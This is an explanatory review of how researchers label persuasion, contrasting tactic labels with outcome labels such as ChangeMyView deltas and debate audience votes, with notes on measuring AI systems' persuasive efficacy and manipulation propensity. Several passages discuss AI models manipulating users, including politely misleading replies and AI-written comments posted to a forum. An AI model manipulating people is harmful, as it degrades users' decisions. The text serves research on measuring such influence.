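# Persuasion outcomes and argument quality judgments as labels for coding AI influence

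## Labelling what an argument does instead of how it works

Researchers who study persuasion label arguments so they can compare them across large collections of forum posts, speeches, advertisements and, lately, conversations with AI systems. Many labels name a technique, such as an appeal to fear. Others record whether the argument changed anyone's mind, or how convincing a judge found it.

Suppose Maria gets this text from a neighbour: "Everyone else on the street has signed the petition for a new crossing. You're the only one holding out." A coder with a checklist of tactics would probably mark it as social pressure. A coder who works from outcomes would count it as a success if Maria signed and a failure if she deleted it, regardless of its wording. The first coder is using a tactic label, which names the technique a message uses. The second is using an effect-based label, which records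 what a message did to an audience or how persuasive judges think it is.

### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is intentional influence on someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Some philosophers use the word only for honest argument. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use it more widely, partly because a person or AI system instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix honest and dishonest methods. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, also treat it as an umbrella term. The term excludes coercion, because a person can in principle resist persuasion.

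The umbrella term covers two methods. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that the target can examine. Manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning, for example by deception or by exploiting a bias. If the neighbour had written that cars hit eleven people at the junction last year, and attached the council's figures, Maria could have checked them and decided whether they justified a crossing. The text she actually got contains almost no information about the crossing, and if it works, it does so by making it uncomfortable to refuse.

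El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by AI systems. In both, the system communicates in a manner likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. An output is rationally persuasive if it does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. Because the definitions require only that these effects be likely, an output can be manipulative even if it convinces no one.

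Philosophers agree less about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that gets around reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A popular version of the first family requires the influence to be hidden, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation in similar terms, as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. But guilt trips and peer pressure are rarely hidden. Maria can see what her neighbour is doing, so a checklist that required covertness would miss the text, while one that included pressure would catch it. The broader wording, "bypasses or undermines", can cover both hidden influence and open pressure.

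The definitions used here all describe a process and leave the result open. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, and an attempt can fail. (By contrast, Anne Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, applies only once the target has fallen short.) Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, likewise define both methods as processes.

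An argument's "result" can mean whether it influenced the target or whether it left the target worse off, and the method used determines neither. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives paternalistic nudges as an example of manipulation that might benefit people. Conversely, El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. As Akbulut and colleagues read it, however, the European Union's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, and prohibits such practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

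### Why outcomes appeal to people who code AI influence

Annotators have to interpret an argument to apply a tactic checklist. Whether "everyone else has signed" is a threat of isolation or a relevant fact about local opinion may depend on whether it is true, how the neighbours get along, and what the writer was trying to do. The moral background can also change the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they were planning was seriously wrong.

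For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a project on detecting manipulation in conversations, five college students read each dialogue, said whether it contained any mental manipulation, and if so picked the techniques from a list. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Nobody can tell feigned innocence from real innocence without judging what the speaker knows.

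Intent is even harder to establish with an AI system. Jones and Bergen report that scholars disagree on whether language models have beliefs or intentions in any useful sense. Researchers can instead investigate where the behaviour comes from. A model may produce persuasive text because its training data contained examples, because its developers rewarded it for persuading people, or because a user told it to persuade. But an annotator with only a transcript usually can't see these causes.

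Labelling by outcome seems to avoid these problems. A coder can record whether Maria signed without guessing what the neighbour meant. The label also comes from the person who received the argument, and sometimes it already exists, as on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members mark the replies that changed their view.

Effect-based labels are appealing, but "simply observed" overstates how directly we can see an effect. We can observe that Maria signed after reading the text, but saying the text made her sign is a causal claim, and she might have signed anyway. Each way of producing an effect-based label handles this uncertainty about cause differently.

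### Reported change, measured change and judged convincingness

People often run together three things when they call an argument persuasive.

One persuasion outcome is a change of mind that the person reports. Maria tells the neighbour, "All right, you've convinced me." On ChangeMyView, the original poster, who stated the view and invited others to change it, can acknowledge such a change by awarding a delta. This kind of report includes a causal claim, since Maria credits the message with changing her mind. But she may be wrong about her own reasons, or just being polite.

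A researcher can instead measure belief change, the difference between a person's stated opinion before and after reading a message or holding a conversation. Maria rates her support for the crossing at 3 out of 7, reads the text, and rates it again at 5. She makes no claim about why her rating changed, and may not notice that it did. The researcher has to infer the cause, and needs a comparison group to rule out drift. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments in this field, describes a propaganda study by Goldstein and colleagues that shows why. After reading an article written by the language model GPT-3, 43.5 per cent of participants agreed with its thesis, but 24.4 per cent of people who had read no article also agreed with it.

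The last is a third party's judgment of convincingness, which is how persuasive a judge finds an argument, whether or not it changes the judge's own opinion. For example, someone who has never seen the street reads the neighbour's text beside another one and picks the more convincing of the two. Crowd workers make large numbers of these comparisons, and many collections of labelled arguments are based on their choices.

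Only reported change and measured change are effects on the person whose response supplies the label. The stranger's rating is a judgment of the argument, or perhaps a prediction of how other people would react. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* classes such ratings as proxy measures and warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive and keep their own opinion. It also describes experiments by Matz and colleagues in which tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles sometimes raised the amounts they would pay or donate, but this effect was smaller and less consistent than the effect on ratings of persuasiveness.

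Maria might also sign just to keep the peace, without changing her opinion of the crossing. A coder who records signatures would count this as a success, but one who records belief change would not. Both would be right about what they measured, which is a good reason to ask what changed, in whom, and according to whom whenever a label is based on an effect.

### Crossing method with result

A message's method and its result vary independently, so four combinations are possible. In this example, the neighbour's actual text is the manipulative message, and the version with the council's accident figures is the rational one.

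| | Success: Maria signs | Failure: Maria does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | She checks the accident figures and thinks they justify a crossing. | She checks the figures and thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. |
| **Manipulation** | She signs so as not to be the odd one out. | She notices the pressure and ignores it. |

An effect label ignores how an argument worked, so Maria's case gets the same label whether she signed after weighing the figures or because she gave in. The neighbour's text gets the same tactic label, social pressure, whether or not it leads to a signature. A researcher with only effect labels can't tell how much of an AI system's success came from manipulation, and will miss every manipulative attempt that failed. With only tactic labels, the researcher can count the attempts but can't tell whether any of them had any effect.

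Efficacy is how often or how strongly a persuader changes beliefs or behaviour, and propensity is how often a persuader uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues measure both. They call the first "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because a participant's change of belief may follow from manipulative cues, other persuasion, or both.

Real messages don't always fit a single row. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites solid evidence about the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is always a clear line, since a persuader can build a misleading case entirely from true facts by leaving some out. An annotator who must pick one row for the coach will leave out part of what the coach did, so a dataset that allows several labels per message is better for such cases.

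Communication researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, O'Keefe (2003) objected to defining kinds of message by their effects ("manipulation" here means an experimenter deliberately varying something). His most telling example is argument quality, which ordinarily means how good an argument is by some stated standard. Researchers using the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, instead identified "strong" arguments by testing them on people. They had one group rate a pool of arguments for persuasiveness, built messages from the high-rated and low-rated ones, and asked a second group to write down their thoughts while reading. If those thoughts were mostly favourable, they called the arguments strong.

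O'Keefe argued that labelling arguments by their effects doesn't explain what a strong argument contains, so writers can only be advised to use arguments that people react to favourably. He recommended describing messages by their intrinsic features and then testing the effects of those features.

Effect labels leave out how a message works. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether an AI system manipulates people, and not only whether it changes their minds, because manipulation is defined by how the message works. However, O'Keefe granted that message features and audience responses don't separate cleanly. The meaning of a message, for instance, is hard to determine without a reader. Tactic labels have the same problem. "You're the only one holding out" puts pressure on someone who cares what the neighbours think, but means little to someone who is moving away next week.

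### Reading agreement coefficients and rank correlations

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which independent annotators give the same item the same label. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa (for two annotators) and Fleiss' kappa (for more than two) correct for chance by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by its maximum possible value, which is 1 minus the chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

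Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score considerably. When Dementaviciute and colleagues compared an AI judge with 211 human verdicts, the two matched 77 per cent of the time, but kappa was 0.62, which implies that chance would have produced a match in roughly 40 per cent of cases. *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models interpret indirect speech such as sarcasm, shows a wider gap. Its human raters, three to a scenario, matched the majority answer 61 per cent of the time, which overstates their agreement because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. All three agreed on only 14 per cent of the scenarios, and kappa was 0.21. By convention, researchers call that "fair" and call 0.429, the kappa for the five students in *SELF-PERCEPT*, "moderate". Some remarks support more than one reading, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless.

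A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. Spearman's coefficient (rho) is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when you can predict little about one from the other. With five arguments, swapping the top two lowers rho from 1 to 0.9, while swapping the first and last lowers it to −0.6. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked fifteen AI models with eight automated tests of persuasiveness and found a mean rho of 0.25 between tests, so a model's rank on one test was a poor predictor of its rank on another.

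What a correlation between ratings and persuasion shows depends on whether the researchers compared people or messages. A message with a higher average rating than its rival doesn't necessarily change more minds, even though the readers who rate a message most highly may well be the ones who change their minds most.

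## Changes of mind acknowledged on ChangeMyView

Posters on ChangeMyView award deltas to acknowledge a change of mind. Deltas are convenient labels because each one points to a specific piece of text, and researchers can get them without running an experiment or paying annotators.

### Who awards a delta, and for what

*Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2023) summarises ChangeMyView's rules. Original posters must hold the view themselves, show that they are open to changing it, explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, and be willing to talk within three hours of posting. Anyone who replies directly to the post (a "challenger") must question at least one aspect of the view, contribute something meaningful, and not be rude or hostile.

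To award a delta, the poster replies to the successful comment with the symbol Δ and explains how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and updates a public leaderboard. Under the forum's instructions, any user whose view changes should award a delta, whether or not they started the discussion (quoted in The Next Web, 2019). Researchers who want to know if the original poster changed their mind therefore have to exclude deltas awarded by other users.

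The explanation is probably the most informative part of a delta, because in it the poster describes what changed. But most studies of the forum turn deltas into yes-or-no labels, which omit the explanation.

### How Tan and colleagues paired winners with losers

Most later studies reuse the collection from *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), which covers the forum's discussions from its opening in January 2013 to the start of September 2015. It contains 20,626 discussion trees (a tree is a post with all the replies beneath it) and about 1.26 million messages. Tan and colleagues counted only deltas from original posters and kept the last four months aside for testing.

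If they had simply compared all the winning replies with all the losing ones, they would have learned a lot about topics and posters and less about arguments. Posters change their minds more readily about food than about government, for instance. So they compared replies to the same post. For each challenger who won a delta, they found the losing challenger in the same discussion whose opening reply used the most similar words. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, after removing very common words such as "the" and "of":

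J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two opening replies. The top of the fraction is the number of words that appear in both, and the bottom is the number that appear in at least one. If one reply has 40 distinct words, the other has 60, and they share 20, then they have 80 distinct words between them and the similarity is 20/80, or 0.25.

Two replies with similar vocabulary probably make similar points, so any difference in their success should be due more to how the challengers expressed those points. The control is rough, though, because "speed limits save lives" and "speed limits do not save lives" have a similarity of 1 if "do" and "not" are excluded as common words.

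Tan and colleagues also filtered the pairs, dropping opening replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which were clarifying questions. They required at least ten challengers in the discussion and at least three failed attempts before the poster's last reply. A poster who was still writing after three failed attempts had probably seen a fair number of counterarguments, but may not have read the losing reply in the pair. These filters left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. Each pair contains one winner, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

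In one of their example pairs, the poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed they like as long as they aren't reckless, because drivers who feel comfortable drive better. The first challenger, C1, asked in a numbered list who decides what counts as reckless, how drivers would judge when to pass each other, and how insurers and courts would work out who was to blame for a crash. The other challenger, C2, asked the poster to imagine a road on which everyone picks their own speed, and described coming up behind a car doing 40 when you are doing 65, with barely time to react. C2 argued that speed limits let drivers know what to expect from everyone else.

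C2 won, and the delta is compatible with several explanations. C2's reply is longer, at roughly 190 words against 110. It also raised a danger the poster hadn't mentioned, large differences in speed, whereas C1 spent much of the reply on the poster's own word, "reckless". C2's reply is also more frightening. A coder with a tactic checklist might mark "horrific" and "many many accidents" as an appeal to fear, while another coder might see a sound explanation of why mixed speeds cause crashes, and the delta can't be used to decide between these readings.

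### Length, wording and timing

The simplest way to predict the winner of a pair is to pick the text with more words. Tan and colleagues found that this was right 60 per cent of the time when they compared opening replies, and 66 per cent when they compared everything each challenger wrote in the exchange.

Longer replies have room for more reasons and evidence, so some of their advantage may reflect better arguments. Length may also help simply because it looks like effort. Either way, length confounds attempts to learn from deltas which tactics persuade people. A tactic that takes many words, such as telling a personal story, will tend to appear in longer replies and may get the credit for their success.

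To control for length, Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, so word count could predict the winning reply no better than chance. Measures of how far a reply's vocabulary overlapped with the original post predicted the winner 65.1 per cent of the time on full opening replies and almost as often on the shortened ones. A model that used the individual words of the replies was right 59.6 per cent of the time on the full versions.

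Winning replies shared fewer content words with the post than losing replies did, but more function words. This may be because posters respond to new material in a familiar style. Winning replies also linked to more outside sources and used calmer language.

Later studies support the findings on length and new vocabulary. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, reanalyzed the same corpus, keeping only the deltas that posters gave directly to an opening reply. They paired each winning reply with a random losing reply from the same discussion, giving 3,016 pairs. Of the nine textual features they tested, reply length had the strongest association with winning a delta, and replies that differed more from the post also won deltas more often. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compares members at the top of the leaderboard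 with equally active members who persuade people less often. The top members also wrote longer comments and cited outside evidence more often.

Tan and colleagues also found that, in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The pattern held among people using the forum for the first time, so it probably isn't just a result of experienced members replying sooner. Early challengers may make the best points before others can, or posters may tire of reading. Within the matched pairs, entry order predicts success much less accurately than length does. Picking the earlier challenger was right only 54.3 per cent of the time in the training data.

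Challengers who replied five times in a back-and-forth with the poster earned a delta in about one in 3,000 cases, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times earned one. Posters who are convinced have little reason to keep arguing, so the exchanges that reach a fifth round are mostly ones in which the poster still disagrees. The low rate therefore doesn't show that a fifth reply does harm.

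The challenger's place in the discussion is another confound. Dambanemuya and colleagues mapped who replied to whom just before each delta, and found that a challenger's position in this network helped predict success beyond the language of the argument. They suggest that some of this may be social influence. But a strong argument also attracts replies, so a central position could be a sign of a good argument as much as a separate cause of persuasion.

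Tan and colleagues made no causal claims about their findings. Comparing two replies to the same post holds the poster and the stated view constant, which is an advantage over comparing unrelated texts. But the replies can still differ in who wrote them, when they arrived, and what the poster had already read.

### When a delta is missing

The poster may never have read a reply that received no delta, even though it looks like a failure in the data. In the 3,051 discussions that Dambanemuya and colleagues studied, the average post drew 93 comments from 38 challengers. Only 1.09 per cent of the comments counted as persuasive, but this does not show that the posters considered and rejected all the rest.

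Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) point out in *Changing Views* that a poster may stop commenting after an argument persuades them, so nobody else can tell whether it worked. They also note that when several people argue with one poster, an outsider can't tell whose argument persuaded the poster unless the poster names it.

This creates a problem for the matched pairs. If two challengers make the same good point and the poster gives a delta to the one they read first, the other reply loses only because the poster's view had already changed. Tan and colleagues may have made such cases more common by choosing the losing reply whose vocabulary was most similar to the winning reply's. Their pairs are good for studying differences in style, but a losing reply might have succeeded on its own.

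One partial remedy is to keep only the comments that the poster answered. *Attentive Interaction Model* (Jo, Poddar and colleagues, 2018) did this with the Tan corpus. This removes most of the doubt about whether the poster read the comment, but it also excludes every comment that the poster read and chose to ignore. Deltas are also rare in the resulting data, with only 1,890 among the 42,710 comments in the training set (about 4 per cent).

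Jo and colleagues also read a sample of winning and losing comments and noticed that challengers often corrected details or minor points in the poster's reasoning. These corrections usually had little effect, even when they were valid. A correct reply can fail to earn a delta because the poster's view never depended on the point it refuted. Anyone who uses a missing delta as a sign of poor argument quality would mark such replies down for the wrong reason.

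### When a delta is present

Posters award the same symbol, a delta, for very different amounts of change. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) distinguish full reversals, modifications of the original view, and concessions in which the poster grants a good point without really changing their mind.

Malone (2017), in a radio report for NPR, described a delta at the small end of this range. Liz Weeks had defended cash as a gift, arguing that a gift should do as much as possible for the recipient. About 35 pages of discussion didn't change her mind. Then someone accepted her idea of what gifts are for but pointed out that people don't always know the best thing to buy for themselves, so cash won't always do the most for them. Weeks thought this was a very good point and awarded a delta. She had accepted an exception to her argument without having to give up the principle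 behind it.

Jo and colleagues give a similar example. A poster had dismissed DNA tests, especially for dogs, as worthless. The winning reply explained how the genetic markers in such tests can mutate, and concluded that the tests have limitations but aren't useless. This conceded part of the poster's complaint, so a poster could accept the reply and remain fairly sceptical about DNA tests.

In a yes-or-no dataset, both awards count the same as a complete reversal. A researcher using a seven-point rating scale would record a smaller change if Maria's support for the crossing rose from 3 to 4 than if it rose from 3 to 7, but on ChangeMyView she might award one delta in either case.

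The setting also affects who awards deltas and why. Original posters have volunteered to hear objections and accepted that they may be wrong. Freeborn and colleagues note that they also tend to be fluent in English and interested in good-faith debate. The award is public, and Malone reports that the forum encourages people to be proud of changing their view. Some posters might therefore withhold a delta to avoid admitting defeat publicly, and others might award one partly to be polite or to look open-minded, which would look the same in the data as a sincere one.

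Researchers cannot check a delta by measuring inter-annotator agreement, because only the original poster knows whether their mind changed, which leaves no second annotator to compare against.

The share of posters who award a delta also depends heavily on which discussions researchers keep. Tan and colleagues analysed discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, and about 30 per cent of those posters awarded a delta. In the subset of the same corpus that Dambanemuya and colleagues used, 57 per cent did. Neither figure is a general rate at which people yield to argument. To interpret an AI system's delta rate, researchers would need to compare it with the rate for human challengers answering the same kind of posts.

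### Whether the change lasts

A delta records when a poster acknowledged a change of view, with no follow-up to check whether the change lasted. A poster may explain the change and return to the old view within days, and the delta will remain.

Some indirect evidence suggests that deltas go with lasting changes. In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023) compared the political and social communities on Reddit where people commented in the year before and the year after they posted on ChangeMyView. For a handful of communities, people who had awarded a delta were significantly more likely to join or leave. For example, they were roughly 20 per cent more likely to leave a forum for Donald Trump's supporters.

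This suggests that at least some deltas are more than politeness. It is weaker evidence that the particular change of view lasted, and a researcher who wants to know that would have to ask the person again. People can leave a political forum for many reasons, and someone already losing interest in one may be readier both to award a delta and to leave. ChangeMyView users in general, whether or not they had awarded a delta, were also more likely to change communities than similar users of a general question-and-answer forum.

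### What moderators take out

Moderators remove comments that break the rules, which affects what tactics appear in the data. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, obtained the moderators' own records. Between January 2015 and March 2018, moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand, for reasons ranging from personal hostility to a lack of substance, such as a joke or a link with no argument. Users who had three comments removed within six months were temporarily banned, so the data also lacks any comments they would have made during that time.

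The public can't see the text of removed comments, so public copies of the forum underrepresent insults and other abusive tactics. Researchers therefore can't use these copies to find out how often such tactics work. A finding that hostility rarely wins deltas is based only on hostility that the moderators missed or tolerated.

However, moderators don't always remove a comment before the poster reacts to it. Srinivasan and colleagues found that removal took more than two hours in about 40 per cent of cases, which left the poster plenty of time to read the comment. The removals also began only in January 2015, after most of the period that the Tan corpus covers, so this selection should affect later collections more.

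The rules also target some bad tactics much more than others. Moderators didn't remove comments for their topic or content if the comments followed the rules. A challenger who called the poster an idiot risked removal, while one who politely cited a misleading statistic or invented a personal story could stay within the rules and earn a delta. This is a serious gap for research on AI systems, because a language model can easily be courteous and misleading in the same reply. The forum's data probably contain a good deal of polite manipulation that isn't labeled.

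### Newer corpora and how well models predict deltas

*Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020) extends the record to September 2017. It includes pairs of winning and losing comments with their similarity scores, and a separate set of posts for predicting which opinions are open to change. It also adds participants' earlier posts elsewhere on Reddit, the subjects they mention, and personality measures based on their word choice. Researchers can use these details to begin asking whether an argument won because of how it was written or who read it.

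Many researchers still prefer the older corpus. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, uses it. *I understand your perspective* (2026) also uses it, because the comments all date from before 2016 and so were not written by language models. Later discussions may include AI-written comments, and researchers at the University of Zurich have deliberately posted AI-written replies on the forum.

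Predicting deltas has remained difficult. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, including OpenAI's o3, on the matched pairs. When shown both replies and asked which was more persuasive, the models tended to choose the second one regardless of content. When the models scored each reply separately, they gave the winner the higher score only 54 to 57 per cent of the time, which is less accurate than counting words would have been. Asking the models to reason about specific persuasion strategies improved the results.

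Chen and colleagues asked eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, to play the original poster and decide whether a reply had changed their view. The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappas between 0.079 and 0.178, and considerably more with one another. They also favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the post, whereas the real posters more often rewarded replies that departed from it.

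| Study | Method | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Pick the longer of two matched replies | 60% (opening replies), 66% (full exchanges) | 50% |
| Tan and colleagues | Use overlap with the original post | 65.1% (opening replies) | 50% |
| Labruna and colleagues | Language models score each reply separately | 54–57% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models judge one reply at a time, half of them winners | 54–59% | 50% |

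More elaborate methods haven't made predictions much more accurate. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) used a language model to describe how pairs of replies differ, and a statistical model to turn those descriptions into scores for features that people can understand. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of established methods, but people could see what they were based on.

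Information about the poster seems to help predict deltas, as one would expect if the same argument persuades one reader and not another. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, trained a system to search a poster's earlier Reddit comments and write a short profile for the model making the prediction. One of their measures was F1, which combines the share of predicted deltas that were real with the share of real deltas that the model found. With the profiles, F1 for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 33 to 47 per cent.

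The results look more modest on another measure in the same study, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen winning comment higher than a randomly chosen losing one, so guessing would give 0.5. It rose from 0.65 to 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B and fell from 0.64 to 0.63 for GPT-4o mini. There was also almost no agreement between the models on which of a poster's earlier comments were useful. If the profiles captured a stable trait that made a person easier to persuade, agreement should have been higher.

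Better models may well raise these scores, but nobody knows how high they can go. Whether a poster awards a delta depends partly on things outside the text, such as whether the poster was tired, had read the same point an hour earlier, or felt generous. Researchers usually estimate this kind of noise by collecting the label again and seeing how often it changes. They can't do that here, because having already read the argument would affect the poster's second judgment.

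## Audience votes in debates and the effect of who is listening

A delta usually records only the original poster's verdict on a reply. Debates with an audience produce several verdicts on the same exchange, so researchers can check how much an argument's success depends on who is listening.

### Two ways to win on Debate.org

On the website Debate.org, two members argued opposite sides of a claim such as "Preschool is a waste of time" for up to five rounds, and other members voted. *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) describes a dataset of 78,376 of these debates, held between October 2007 and November 2017, with 199,210 votes, or about two and a half per debate. The dataset also includes 45,348 user profiles, where users could list their age, income, education, religion, political ideology, and positions on 48 controversial issues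 such as abortion and the death penalty.

Voters reported which side they agreed with before and after the debate. They also compared the debaters on four criteria, with ties allowed. Better conduct earned a debater one point, better spelling and grammar one, more reliable sources two, and more convincing arguments three.

Researchers can pick the winner by points or by the number of voters who changed their stance, and the two methods can disagree. A voter can find one debater's arguments more convincing and still score the debate 4–3 for the other on manners, spelling and sources. Counting changes of stance comes closer to measuring belief change, but voters seem to have reported both their earlier and later stances after the debate, so they probably had to recall the earlier one.

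Results from the two methods tend to correlate. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied an earlier collection of 67,315 debates. Of the four points of comparison, convincing arguments correlated most strongly with both the total score and the number of voters won over.

### How much the voter's beliefs predict

In the 2018 study, Durmus and Cardie tried to predict individual votes. For politics, they took debates between a conservative and a liberal, kept the voters who described themselves as one or the other, and predicted which debater each voter would give more points. For religion, they took debates between people of different religious ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian, kept only the voters who had changed their stance, and predicted which debater had convinced them. They then repeated both tests on debates about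 any topic.

| Prediction | Guessing the commoner side | Voter's match with debaters | Language | Both | Limit for any text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, politics debates | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Points, all topics | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Who changed the voter's stance, religion debates | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 92.9% |
| Who changed the voter's stance, all topics | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% | 95.8% |

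The limit in the last column exists because a model given only the text must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate. If three voters prefer one side and a fourth prefers the other, the model can be right about at most three of them. In the politics debates, about a quarter of votes went against their debate's majority. Even the best possible text-only model would therefore have predicted votes in these debates less accurately than a model given only everyone's ideology.

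However, the 59.6 per cent for language is a poor guide to how much the text matters, because Durmus and Cardie used simple features such as politeness, links and rhetorical questions. A better model of the text might get much closer to the limit.

They concluded that prior beliefs matter more than language. Their politics results support this strongly, but among voters who changed their stance in religion debates, prior beliefs and language were equally good predictors. Voters may give points to the side they already agree with, so ideology could predict points very well without telling us much about persuasion. The two tests also differ in subject and in the kind of ideology, so the change of label may not fully explain the different results.

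Durmus and Cardie (2019) predicted the overall winner on points in 1,635 longer debates. Predictions from information about the people involved were right 68.4 per cent of the time, those from language 60.3 per cent, and those from both 71.4 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for always guessing the more common winner. Much of the information about people concerned the debaters, and the best single predictor was the share of earlier debates that a debater had won. Since people who argue well tend to win, this share may partly measure the quality of their arguments.

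### How Intelligence Squared picks a winner

In Intelligence Squared US, a series of live debates, two teams of two or three experts argue over a motion. Audience members vote for, against or undecided before the debate and again afterwards, and the side whose share of the vote rises more wins. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) collected 108 of these debates, held between 2006 and 2015, for *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*. In the debate on "Millennials don't stand a chance", the For side gained 20 percentage points and the Against side 5, so For won.

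Under this rule, the side with fewer final votes can win. Suppose 100 people attend a debate on whether the council should build the crossing in Maria's street. Beforehand, 55 are for it, 20 are against it and 25 are undecided. Afterwards, 58 are for it, 35 are against it and 7 are undecided. The side for the crossing gained 3 votes and the side against it gained 15, so the side against wins, even though it has 23 fewer final votes.

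The totals also don't tell us who moved. Both of these audiences would produce them:

| Movement | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| For to Against | 0 | 19 |
| Against to For | 0 | 12 |
| Undecided to For | 3 | 10 |
| Undecided to Against | 15 | 8 |
| No change | 82 | 51 |

In audience A, nobody changed sides, and undecided people settled the result. In audience B, 31 people changed sides. The For side won over 12 of its 20 opponents (60 per cent), while Against won over 19 of For's 55 supporters (35 per cent). For also attracted more of the undecided than Against did. It was better at persuading both opponents and undecided people, but it lost the debate because it started with many more supporters who could switch.

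*Winning a Debate* analyses 88 Intelligence Squared debates with data on individual switches. In six of them, the declared winner converted a smaller proportion of both its opponents and the undecided than the loser did, and also finished with fewer votes. In one of the six, on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the For side won over 44 per cent of its opponents and the Against side 26 per cent. Against still won, because its share of the vote rose from 25 to 35 per cent while For's fell from 57 to 56.

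Switches in opposite directions can also cancel out. In a debate on whether Western democracy is "threatening suicide", 8 per cent of the audience moved from For to Against and 8 per cent moved the other way, according to *Thoughts From The Lectern*, from the debate series now called Open to Debate. The undecided share fell from 28 to 6 per cent, and For won because it picked up most of those votes. The net change alone would not show that 16 per cent of the audience had reversed their position.

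Zhang and colleagues liked the voting rule because it separates the debaters' performance from the audience's prior leaning, but it does so only partly, because a popular side has fewer people left to win over. In *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, a debater who won under before-and-after voting complains that someone defending a position nobody holds cannot lose. This is slightly exaggerated, since the other side may gain more of the undecided. But in an analysis of 119 debates published by Open to Debate, unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it, although the pattern was much weaker for politics and economics.

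Scoring debates by conversion rate instead creates the opposite bias. In *Winning a Debate*, sides that began with at least half the vote nearly always won by that measure, because a few converts make up a large percentage of a small opposition.

In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein explains that voters at the Soho Forum, another debate series, can also cheat by first voting against their real opinion and then "switching" to it. He believes that most people vote sincerely and that cheating on the two sides tends to cancel out.

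Intelligence Squared limits the length of speeches and moderates the discussion, and Zhang and colleagues found that word counts predicted the winner of its debates no better than chance. This is a clear advantage over forum data from ChangeMyView, where longer replies win more often. Measures of how far each team pursued its opponents' points, or kept to its own, predicted the winner correctly 63 to 65 per cent of the time. This test used only 105 debates, and many wins were narrow, with the two sides' gains within 10 points of each other in 30 per cent of the full collection. In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues used 118 debates from the same series and warned that its speakers and audiences are more educated than those at most public debates.

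### Prior beliefs and personality in an experiment

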